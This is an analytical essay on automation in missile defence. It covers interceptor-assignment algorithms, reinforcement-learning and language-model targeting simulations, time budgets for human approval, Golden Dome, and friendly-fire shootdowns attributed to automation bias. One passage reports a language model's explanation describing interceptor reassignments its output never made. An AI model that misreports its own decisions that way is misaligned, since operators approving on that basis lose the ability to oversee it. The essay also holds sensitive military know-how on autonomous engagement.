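I would not put much weight on the claim that defences need machine learning because exact assignment is too slow, at least when they fire everything at once. The case for machine learning is stronger when an attack unfolds over time and the defender can fire, check the result and fire again. In the worked example, the defence could fire one interceptor at each threat and save the third for a survivor, choosing the more valuable one if both survive. This reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8 with the same three interceptors. But the software then has to plan for every combination of threats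 that might survive each round, and with 30 threats there are more than a billion combinations.

Simple rules for assigning interceptors to threats can work well. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a mathematical model in which a defender fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and then learns which threats are left. One rule they tested spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible over the surviving threats, regardless of how hard each is to hit. They proved that this rule is optimal when all the threats are equally hard to hit. When the number of interceptors per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule clears the attack, on average, within a fixed number of rounds of the optimal rule. In their numerical tests, rules that accounted for difficulty came close to the optimum.

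Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves a similar result for a single salvo. Spreading the interceptors evenly across the threats is optimal when all the interceptors are identical and all the threats are identical, even if there are fewer interceptors than threats.

Spreading fire evenly also avoids errors from wrong estimates of a threat's difficulty, because the rule doesn't use those estimates. Chen and colleagues recommend it when the difficulties are unknown. However, the rule also ignores correct information, and their model gives every threat the same importance. If the software has data showing that one missile is heading for a hospital and another for a car park, it should use that data. Spreading fire evenly also doesn't prevent the software from targeting a friendly jet.

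### What learned methods offer

Learned methods do most of their computing before the attack. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually adjusts itself to score higher. The result, called a policy, turns a description of the situation into an action, often within milliseconds. The policies described here don't keep learning after training ends. All the results below come from simulations, so they don't show that a method would work in a real air defence system.

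The clearest figure for speed comes from a simulated attack rather than a defence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) describes a policy trained to assign very fast missiles to targets on the ground. Its assignments were nearly as good as a conventional solver's, and it produced them about 1,000 times faster. Speed mattered because the missiles had only 8 to 16 seconds between detecting the targets and reaching them. However, the paper compared the policy with only one open-source solver, and Bertsimas and Paskov's faster exact method came later, so the advantage over the best conventional software may be much smaller.

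Software can also use learning for only the slow part of the calculation. *Fast Assignment in Asset-Guarding Engagements using Function Approximation* (2024), which the U.S. Navy's research office funded, uses a neural network to approximate the output of a slow optimisation program. The network quickly estimates a score for every pairing of an interceptor with a target, and an ordinary assignment method then uses those estimates. This seems a more cautious use of learning, because engineers can still inspect the final step. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) uses learning to steer a single interceptor after launch in simulated chases, which is a separate problem from choosing the target.

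*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to a defender's choice of targets. In each simulated attack, 50 drones fly towards an area with three protected zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points. Four weapons defend the zones. Each must turn towards its target before firing, then recharge for half a second. The policy repeatedly picks one drone for each weapon. Each drone that hits a zone lowers the policy's score by an amount that depends on the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. The simulated sensors make mistakes, and correctly recognise a drone with a medium-sized charge only 40% of the time.

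After training the policy for 80 million steps, Palmas compared it with his own hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks. Average damage was 40.70% with the policy and 52.14% with the rule, a reduction of about 22%. The policy also kept its weapons locked on to a target 66.81% of the time, compared with 53.29% for the rule.

I think the improvement is real within the simulation, but it may be due as much to the weakness of the rule as to the quality of the policy. The rule scores each drone by its explosive power and its distance from the zones, weighted by the zones' size and value. It doesn't account for the drone's speed or how far each weapon would have to turn. A policy that learned to avoid long turns would gain an advantage over this rule, but a programmer could probably write a better rule that avoids them too. Palmas compared the policy with this rule and with random choice, but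 not with an assignment optimiser or an even spread of fire.

The simulation is also simple in places. The defended space is 200 metres across, and the drones follow preset paths, so they never react to the defence. More importantly, every object is hostile and the score includes no penalty for shooting at the wrong thing, so the policy could not learn when to hold fire. Palmas intends the policy to advise a human operator by ranking targets, and lists decoys and field trials as future work.

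### Assignment by a language model

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to assign the interceptors. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. They used a language model because conventional methods need someone to set numerical weights for things like distance and urgency, and weights that suit one attack may not suit another.

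The simulation has ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three sites to protect. At each decision, the software sends the model a written prompt with the distances, closing speeds, time left before each target arrives, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignment. The model returns a row of ten numbers that assigns a target to each interceptor. Other software checks the reply, requests another if it's malformed, and switches to a conventional method if the errors continue. A standard guidance law steers the interceptors between decisions.

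All ten targets were intercepted before they reached a protected zone. Three conventional methods reportedly performed similarly, but the paper gives no figures for them. Each query took one to two seconds. That might be acceptable in a long engagement like the simulated one, which lasted 290 seconds, but would use up a large part of the roughly six seconds that a ship's gun has.

It isn't clear how much the language model contributed. The procedure starts from an assignment that a conventional method can supply, and the model is instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. The targets fly straight and the interceptors are already in the air, so a good first assignment might have succeeded with no further decisions. The paper doesn't report a run that kept the first assignment throughout, which would have been an easy way to test this.

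The paper also claims that the model's decisions are easier to interpret because it can give a reason for them. The paper's example makes me doubt this. The explanation in the sample reply describes reassigning interceptors 4 and 8, but the row of numbers is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. The example may only be meant to illustrate the format, but if a real system produced this reply, an operator who read only the explanation would approve a change that hadn't happened.

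A newer language model might well choose better assignments, but this simulation couldn't show it because every method did about equally well. A more useful test would include attacks that some methods fail to stop, and at least one track that none of them should fire at.

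## How much faster would defence be with more autonomy?

Removing human approval saves only the seconds that approval takes. Those seconds can decide the outcome against a supersonic missile flying just above the sea, which a ship may detect less than half a minute before impact. They make almost no difference against a warhead that spends twenty minutes or more in space. More autonomy also doesn't help if no sensor detects the threat, as at Port Shuaiba, or if the launchers are empty.

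### A time budget for one missile

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. A common approximation for the distance at which a ship's radar can first detect it is:

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{antenna}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{missile}}}\right)$$

The distance d is in kilometres and both heights are in metres. With an antenna 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, the distance is about 25 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers it in 82 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 27 seconds.

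The rest of the timeline depends on the ship and its crew. For illustration, suppose the ship takes 5 seconds to form a track and prepare a shot, approval takes another 10 seconds, and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 82 s | 27 s |
| Share that a 10-second approval takes | 12% | 36% |
| Distance of first interception, automatic | 17.4 km | 10.1 km |
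| Distance of first interception, with approval | 15.2 km | 5.6 km |
| Time left if the interceptor misses, automatic | 58 s | 11 s |
| Time left if the interceptor misses, with approval | 51 s | 6 s |

Waiting for approval means the ship intercepts the slower missile about 2 km closer in, but still has plenty of time to try again. Against the faster missile, the ship loses its second attempt. If recognising a miss takes 3 seconds, an automatic system can still fire again and intercept the missile about 3.7 km away. A crew that must approve each shot has about 3 seconds left at that point, too little for another 10-second approval.

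With a kill probability of 0.7, the faster missile gets through 9% of the time if the ship has two attempts and 30% if it has one (assuming the interceptors miss independently). The crew could get back to 9% by approving two interceptors at once, but that always uses two, while firing the second only after a miss uses 1.3 on average. The crew could also approve in advance a second shot to be fired only if the first misses. In this example, a better approval procedure recovers most of what full automation would gain.

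Detecting the missile from farther away can add as much time as automation. Raising the antenna from 16 to 36 metres would extend the detection distance to about 33 km and add 9 seconds against the faster missile, almost as much as removing the approval. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missile from about 234 km away, more than four minutes before impact. The ship would then need an interceptor that it could guide beyond its own horizon using the aircraft's data.

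Operators have much less time to approve an engagement in the last few kilometres. A gun that takes about six seconds from detection to engagement can't be held back ten seconds for approval, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether it may fire.

### Twenty missiles at once

Approval becomes a more serious bottleneck when many missiles arrive together. If one operator takes 5 seconds to approve each shot, approving shots at twenty missiles takes 100 seconds. The slower missiles in the example would arrive after 82 seconds, before the operator had finished, and the faster ones would arrive when the operator had approved only five shots.

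A second operator would cut the total to 50 seconds, which is enough for the slower missiles but not the faster ones. One operator could instead approve all twenty shots together in 5 seconds, but nobody would have examined each track, and a friendly jet among the twenty would be easy to overlook. Automatic mode removes the queue but poses the same risk to the jet.

Interceptors may also have to wait for guidance from the ship's radar. Suppose the ship can guide only four interceptors at a time, for 15 seconds each. Guiding twenty would take 75 seconds even with instant approval, so full automation would still be too slow for the faster missiles. Interceptors with their own seekers reduce this problem because they depend less on the ship's radar.

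However fast it reacts, a battery with 32 interceptors ready to fire can destroy at most 32 of 40 incoming missiles, and only if every shot hits. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, General Michael Guetlein (2026) told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons is economically untenable in the long run. Guetlein directs Golden Dome, the planned defence of the US homeland, so this warning goes against his incentive to present missile defence favourably.

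### Intercontinental missiles

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The engines burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and spends less than a minute falling through the atmosphere.

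A 10-second approval takes up less than 1% of a warhead's time in space. Telling the warhead from decoys and debris is a much harder problem. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), the transcript of an online discussion, Michael Griffin, a former head of research at the Pentagon, describes a "threat cloud" of objects and says a defender can never be really sure which one is real. Deciding to fire sooner wouldn't solve this problem. Griffin's former deputy, Lisa Porter, suggests in the same discussion that machine learning might help, but warns that there is little data to train it on.

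Attacking the missile in its boost phase avoids much of this problem. The exhaust is bright, and the missile has usually not yet released its warheads and decoys. But the defence has to work out where the missile is heading before it can aim. The American Physical Society expects this to take until about 65 seconds after launch for North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, and 45 seconds for its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out sooner. To be useful, an interceptor has to hit the Hwasong-15 by about 285 seconds after launch and the Hwasong-18 by about 165. That leaves about 220 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and 120 for the Hwasong-18, and any time spent on a decision leaves the interceptor less time to fly.

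Interceptors in orbit can get close enough to attack missiles during this phase, but they circle the Earth continuously, so most are out of range at any moment. A defence therefore needs many of them to have one in the right place. If each has less time to fly, it can reach a smaller area, so the defence needs even more. The American Physical Society calculated how many more it would take to allow 30 seconds for a decision.

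| Missiles launched together | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

The increase is larger for the Hwasong-18 because 30 seconds is a larger share of a shorter window. The area an interceptor can reach grows roughly with the square of its flight time. Cutting the flight from 220 seconds to 190 shrinks the area by about a quarter, while cutting it from 120 to 90 shrinks it by 44%. The real loss is somewhat greater, since the interceptor spends about the first 40 seconds accelerating.

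The study's costs for the smallest system imply $20 million to $33 million per interceptor, including launch. At those prices, the 600 extra interceptors for a salvo of four Hwasong-15s would cost roughly $12 billion to $20 billion, though cheaper launches could reduce this a good deal. The extra interceptors would give people half a minute to check whether the launch was really an intercontinental missile or something else, including a deliberate imitation.

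These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the interceptors work perfectly, that the enemy uses no countermeasures, and that the defence doesn't try to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states.

The same 30 seconds would shorten the reach of interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea by about 120 km against a Hwasong-15. Full automation would not be fast enough against a Hwasong-18 launched towards Boston from the north of the country, because the study found no usable position even for its faster interceptor with zero decision time.

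### Orbiting interceptors since Brilliant Pebbles

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) traces the idea of putting interceptors in orbit to BAMBI, a U.S. Air Force programme of 1961. The idea attracted most attention in the 1980s as part of President Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which led to a design called Brilliant Pebbles.

Each "pebble" was a small interceptor inside a satellite casing called a life jacket, which supplied power and protection. It carried its own sensor for detecting launches, so it didn't need a separate layer of satellites to find a target. The same machine would therefore start the engagement sequence and carry out the attack. By 1991 the plan called for 4,600 pebbles at about $1.4 million each, or $3.4 million in 2026 money. The government cancelled the programme in 1993.

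The case for Brilliant Pebbles relied on a generous estimate of how long a defence had to stop a missile. In 1990, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two of its main supporters, assumed about 600 seconds for a Soviet SS-18. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds. The 600 seconds also included the time the missile took to release its ten warheads, and nine of them would already be gone by the time an interceptor arrived at 595 seconds. No plausible reduction in approval time could make up for overestimating the time available by more than five minutes.

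Stein and colleagues use "release time" to mean the whole delay between the enemy's launch and the interceptor's, including detection, assessment and any human decision. They consider release times of 15, 30 and 45 seconds. At 30 seconds, with interceptors that reach 4 km per second, they estimate that a defence would need more than 5,000 interceptors to cover a North Korean base with four launchers. The estimate assumes missiles that burn for only 100 seconds, which North Korea might not be able to build yet.

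A 15-second delay would require much better sensors and a highly automated system, and would leave practically no time for anyone to decide whether to fire. Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. An enemy could also use up the interceptors by launching cheap, unarmed rockets that resemble real missiles. Stein and colleagues infer that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, assumed a delay of about this length in a recent report. If they are right, the CBO's figures for orbiting interceptors are already based on a system that doesn't wait for human approval.

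### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the programme in January 2025 and asked for it to include interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon has not published the design. Riki Ellison, founder of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, says officials described three main levels to industry in August 2025: one in space, an upper layer and an "under layer". Guetlein calls the programme a "system of systems" that will connect existing weapons with new ones.

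Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035, of which Congress had provided $22.9 billion by April 2026. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully meets Trump's order. Guetlein replied that this estimate did not reflect "what we're building", according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. Both estimates could be right, since they cover different periods and probably different systems.

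The part due by 2028 is much more modest than what the original order called for, and is meant to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. Defense Daily suggests that it could resemble the existing ground-based defence in Alaska, with Patriot and other batteries added. The fuller version is due in 2035. Orbiting interceptors are at an early stage. ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reports that all 12 developers have passed the first of four demonstration stages and that prototypes should fly in 2027.

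The amount of autonomy in Golden Dome depends more on command and control (C2) than on any single weapon. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's space and missile defence forces, wants to stop tying each battery's launchers to its own radar and control station, so that the system can use "any sensor, best shooter, right C2", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). A distant radar could then provide a track for whichever launcher had the best shot. This would help with late detection, as the aircraft's radar did in the ship example. It would also mean solving the assignment problem for the whole country instead of for one battery.

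The programme's first two large tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, concentrated on this software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said that the tests checked the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest distances the military had tried, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein called the tests very promising but gave few details. Officials haven't disclosed how long an engagement took or whether a person approved it, so the tests don't yet show how much time automation saves. Officials plan larger tests over the next year if Congress provides the money, and most of the programme's 2027 request depends on a disputed budget bill.

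Officials have been fairly vague about what AI will do. Marcia Holmes, another deputy director, said that AI and autonomy will "change how we deploy and use our weapons" (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026). Defense One (2025) reported that officials had described AI-enabled fire control to companies without explaining what it would mean in practice. It could mean anything from ranking threats on a screen to firing without approval, and these would affect the time budget very differently.

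### The case for full automation

Porter makes the most far-reaching case for autonomy. She argues that Golden Dome will leave no time for a human in or on the loop, and therefore needs "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control". She accepts that 20 minutes per missile would be plenty of time for a person, but she thinks planners have to expect a large attack from many places, with jammed communications, false data and parts of the defence out of action. She thinks no command centre would have a complete picture of the battle in real time under those conditions.

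Her main figure is for a single interceptor chasing a hypersonic glider, a weapon that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. She says the interceptor has less than about seven seconds between its last course update and the moment its own sensor must find the target.

That is a good argument for letting the interceptor steer itself, as Patriot's newer interceptors already do near the end of their flight. It doesn't show that a person couldn't approve the launch, because the seven seconds begin after the interceptor is fired. To show that there is no time for approval, she would need a figure for the time between identifying the target and the last useful moment to fire.

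Her argument about damaged communications is stronger. If a launcher loses contact with its commanders during a large attack, it must either act on its own or do nothing. Commanders could still decide in advance which launchers may fire without orders and at which targets, as the crew of an Aegis ship does when it sets its doctrine. The system would be fully autonomous during the attack, but within limits that people had time to consider. The false data that Porter expects is also a reason for caution, because a system that nobody checks could fire at targets an enemy has invented.

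Griffin agrees with Porter about autonomy but calls attacking boosting missiles from space "a fool's errand". He puts the chance that a given interceptor is close enough at under 1%. The American Physical Society similarly found that it takes 400 interceptors to guarantee that one can reach a single Hwasong-15, even with no decision time.

Patrick Biltgen, who leads work on AI for space at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, says that "the human is the weak point in the loop". SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025) reports that he thinks a "full auto mode" may be necessary in some scenarios, if it passes proper testing. The same article quotes Rob Mitrevski of the arms company L3Harris, who says AI will be critical for matching interceptors to threats quickly. Conventional solvers are already fast, so speed alone is a weak reason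 to use AI for that.

Biltgen and Mitrevski both work for companies that could profit from Golden Dome. Mitrevski runs his company's Golden Dome business, and Booz Allen has proposed Brilliant Swarms, a system of 2,000 orbiting interceptors for about $25 billion. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which hosted Porter and Griffin's discussion, exists to promote missile defences. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but Biltgen's and Mitrevski's published remarks include no time budget that an outsider could check.

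### The case for keeping approval

Most people who argue for human approval don't deny that machines are faster. ATARC's *Space Innovation & Defense* (2025), a paper from a forum for government and technology firms, recommends AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions, "with humans in or on the loop". It also says military uses need safeguards against invented outputs and models that become less accurate as conditions change. Companies also disagree on the limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic shows.

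Dan Wald, also of Booz Allen, takes a milder position than Biltgen. He told Defense One that AI could move people from in the loop to on the loop and still help them act faster. In the example of twenty missiles, this would remove the queue of approvals but leave one supervisor with as little as 27 seconds to notice a mistake among twenty tracks.

Accountability is a separate concern. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that software in military space systems already makes some decisions in milliseconds, under rules written months earlier, before any accountable person can reconstruct them. Detailed records would help investigators afterwards but wouldn't save an aircraft targeted by mistake, whereas human approval might save it if the person approving has enough time and information to notice the error.

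Another option is to give people more time. Sean Gainey, a retired general who led the Army's space and missile defence command until 2026, wants more warning sensors in space for this reason, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*. Earlier warning helps whether or not a human approves the shot, and it doesn't increase the risk of firing at the wrong object.

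The time budgets suggest treating these threats differently. There is time for human approval against warheads in space and against single, slower missiles that the radar detects at a good distance. Requiring approval is hard to justify for a gun with six seconds to respond, or for every shot in a large attack by fast missiles. Boost-phase defence is the most difficult case, because approval is possible but expensive and a mistaken shot could hit another country's rocket, even before considering how rivals would respond to the interceptors.

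### The Army's plan to encode operators' work

The U.S. Army's plan for Golden Dome is mainly to use fewer soldiers. Major General Frank Lozano, who was in charge of buying the Army's missiles and space equipment, described the plan to Defense News in 2025. A launcher typically has a crew of two or three. Lozano wants launchers that operators can run remotely, perhaps with missiles in containers or in the ground that someone needs to visit only every couple of weeks.

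The Army would first list what operators do at every terminal in a fire control centre and at the launchers. It would then identify the data behind each action, write down how operators use that data to decide, and program AI to make the same decisions. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to detect that it lacks the authority to decide and return the decision to a person.

Many of these tasks carry little risk. One of Lozano's examples is checking that a system's clock agrees with satellite time. Automating checks like this could save work and a few seconds without changing who decides to fire. Identification would be harder to encode, because a program built only from recorded data would miss the outside information that operators contribute.

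The companies involved have an interest in how much the Army automates. Lozano said the Army was talking to Anduril, an arms company that had just bought the developer of the fire control software for the Army's new air defence command system. He had also met the French company Safran to discuss routine checks that people could stop doing.

The public description doesn't specify where the trigger points will be or whether the decision to fire will be among them. Their timing matters as much as their number, because an operator who is handed a decision with four seconds left can do little except accept the software's recommendation. The Army would have to set each trigger point early enough for a person to examine the track.

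## Do human supervisors control an automatic system?

A supervisor controls an automatic system only if they can recognise a wrong shot and stop it in time. In the best-known cases of air defences shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft, people could have held fire but lacked the information or training to see that they should. In most of these cases a person seems to have chosen to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the aircraft.

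### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The battery sent a radio challenge and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry summarised by Bode and Watts, and they fired in self-defence.

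The software erred because its classification rule was too broad for this war. The rule was based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was likely to fire. The inquiry also listed the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment as a factor. The crew erred by believing the classification, but the Army had made that error likely by training crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery was also operating alone, and the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

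A person probably approved the shot that brought down the Tornado. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that an operator confirmed the wrong target. The British account of the Tornado incident is consistent with this.

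When commanders put the launchers on standby after this shootdown, they left batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Once the software had classified a track as a ballistic missile, the result depended on the mode and the launcher's status:

| Launcher status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch, though the system still selects targets |
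| Ready | Waits for approval | Fires unless someone stops it |

On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, an officer supervising several batteries from a battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system had already selected its target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

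Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The software produced a false track, and the tactical director overlooked the mode. The organisation wrongly used the launcher status as a safety catch, which wasn't its purpose. An ordinary order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, although its wording hadn't changed.

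An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and calls it hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. To abort, someone would have had to realise within seconds that the order had caused a launch and that the target was false.

In a near miss between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Bode and Watts report that the two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. That is a very high rate per shot, but it doesn't measure how often Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. For that, we would also need to know how many friendly aircraft it tracked without firing.

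### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10.47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter heading straight for them and sent radio warnings on military and civilian channels. The pilots didn't answer, probably because they weren't listening to those channels. The captain decided to fire at 10.51.

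One crucial mistake was that the crew told the captain the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, while Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Bode and Watts think a changed track number was responsible. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was using for it. The number 4474 went to an American jet landing on an aircraft carrier, so anyone who then looked it up would have seen an aircraft losing height. The captain didn't know about the change, and the officer in charge of air defence didn't check the airliner's height himself.

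It isn't entirely clear how much Aegis got right. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Bode and Watts, citing the Pentagon's investigation, write that the system couldn't determine aircraft types and left that judgement to the crew. The investigation seems the better evidence. The height on the display was correct in both accounts.

The system's design was at fault because it confusingly reused a track number in the middle of a fight. The crew misread the situation under great stress and failed to check it. The Navy contributed by loosening the rules of engagement after the attack on the *Stark* the year before. The ship was also operating close to an airfield, so its long-range radar gave it much less warning than usual. This was the first combat operation for an Aegis cruiser, and several senior people in its control room were reportedly uncomfortable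 with the computers.

The crew may have believed accurate data about the wrong aircraft, so it doesn't seem quite right to describe this as a case of too little trust in automation, as some analysts do. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have fixed the problem, but clearer displays might have. The Navy redesigned parts of the interface after a seven-year research project.

The *Sides* received the same radar data through a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. His crew recognised the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

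### USS *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, but nobody died. The cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier that the jets flew from, and the cruiser's identification systems had reportedly degraded beforehand.

The Navy blames people and organisation. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's group, and the group lacked cohesion. Investigators also found a lack of "forceful backup", the practice of firmly challenging a colleague who is about to make a mistake.

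The degraded equipment would count as a machine fault, but it can't be the whole explanation. A crew that knows its identification equipment is unreliable can restrict its own fire or ask the carrier where its jets are. Both require the coordination that the investigators found lacking. The Navy's summary omits the timeline and the mode Aegis was in, so the shot could have come from a sailor's decision or from a rule that the crew had activated earlier.

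### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the day after the drone strike at Port Shuaiba, three American F-15E jets crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake.

Many people assumed this meant missiles fired from the ground. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The newspaper's sources were people familiar with the first incident reports. Central Command declined to comment on whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a country's fighters are part of its air defences.

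Later reports support the *Journal*'s account but don't settle the matter. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reports that America's top general ruled out enemy fire and that Kuwait opened its own investigation. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (September 2026) reports that congressional researchers counted all three losses as friendly fire, and that experts who studied images of the incident thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. The public still had no full explanation of why anyone mistook the jets for enemies.

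If the pilot did fire all three missiles, a person made the decision, so this was not a failure of an automatic missile defence. It is unclear what information he had from ground controllers or the aircraft's sensors. The *Journal*'s source said that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the jets approaching. The crew of the *Vincennes* also fired after a deadly attack on their own side had made everyone more willing to shoot.

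### Why supervisors miss errors

In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley has an obvious interest in this account, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised how the Army had trained crews to use the system. Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will happen much better than when or how often.

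He attributes this partly to Patriot's all-or-nothing automation. In 2003, commanders who wanted a middle setting had to improvise one using the launcher status, and the F/A-18's pilot died as a result.

Operators also struggled to stay vigilant. An Army general described the job to Hawley's colleagues as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events, and trying harder doesn't help for long. An operator who has only been monitoring also has to work out what is going on before stepping in. If that takes 20 seconds and the system fires after 10, an operator with the power to stop the shot won't know in time whether to use it.

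Crews also trusted Patriot too much. The Army was very proud of the system after the 1991 Gulf War, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts note that, according to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9%. The Army's confidence in the automatic mode therefore rested partly on successes that may not have happened.

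Despite this, the Army cut its crews' training and experience after 1991. Training concentrated on rote drills, which can't teach an operator how to deal with a track that makes no sense. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems, but he says that having someone at the console usually satisfied it.

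The Army has since added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. The same kinds of error kept appearing in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

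Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as the Tornado's attackers did, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. They argue that an organisation can reduce or worsen this bias, and compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis.

The Army's system and the Navy's Aegis offer much the same modes, but Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy had several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that their identification equipment might not be working properly.

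However, the Navy's preference for human decisions didn't necessarily mean that it preferred to hold fire. The same manual told crews that if time was short and they got no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could be properly sceptical of its equipment, follow this instruction and still shoot down a friendly jet whose radio was broken.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach prevents every accident. Their study came out in November 2024, and the *Gettysburg* shot down the F/A-18 a month later. The comparison can't establish which approach is safer, because there are few incidents, the documents are decades old and the two systems faced different threats and traffic. But it suggests that an approval step is less of a safeguard than it appears if the crew's instructions encourage them to fire.

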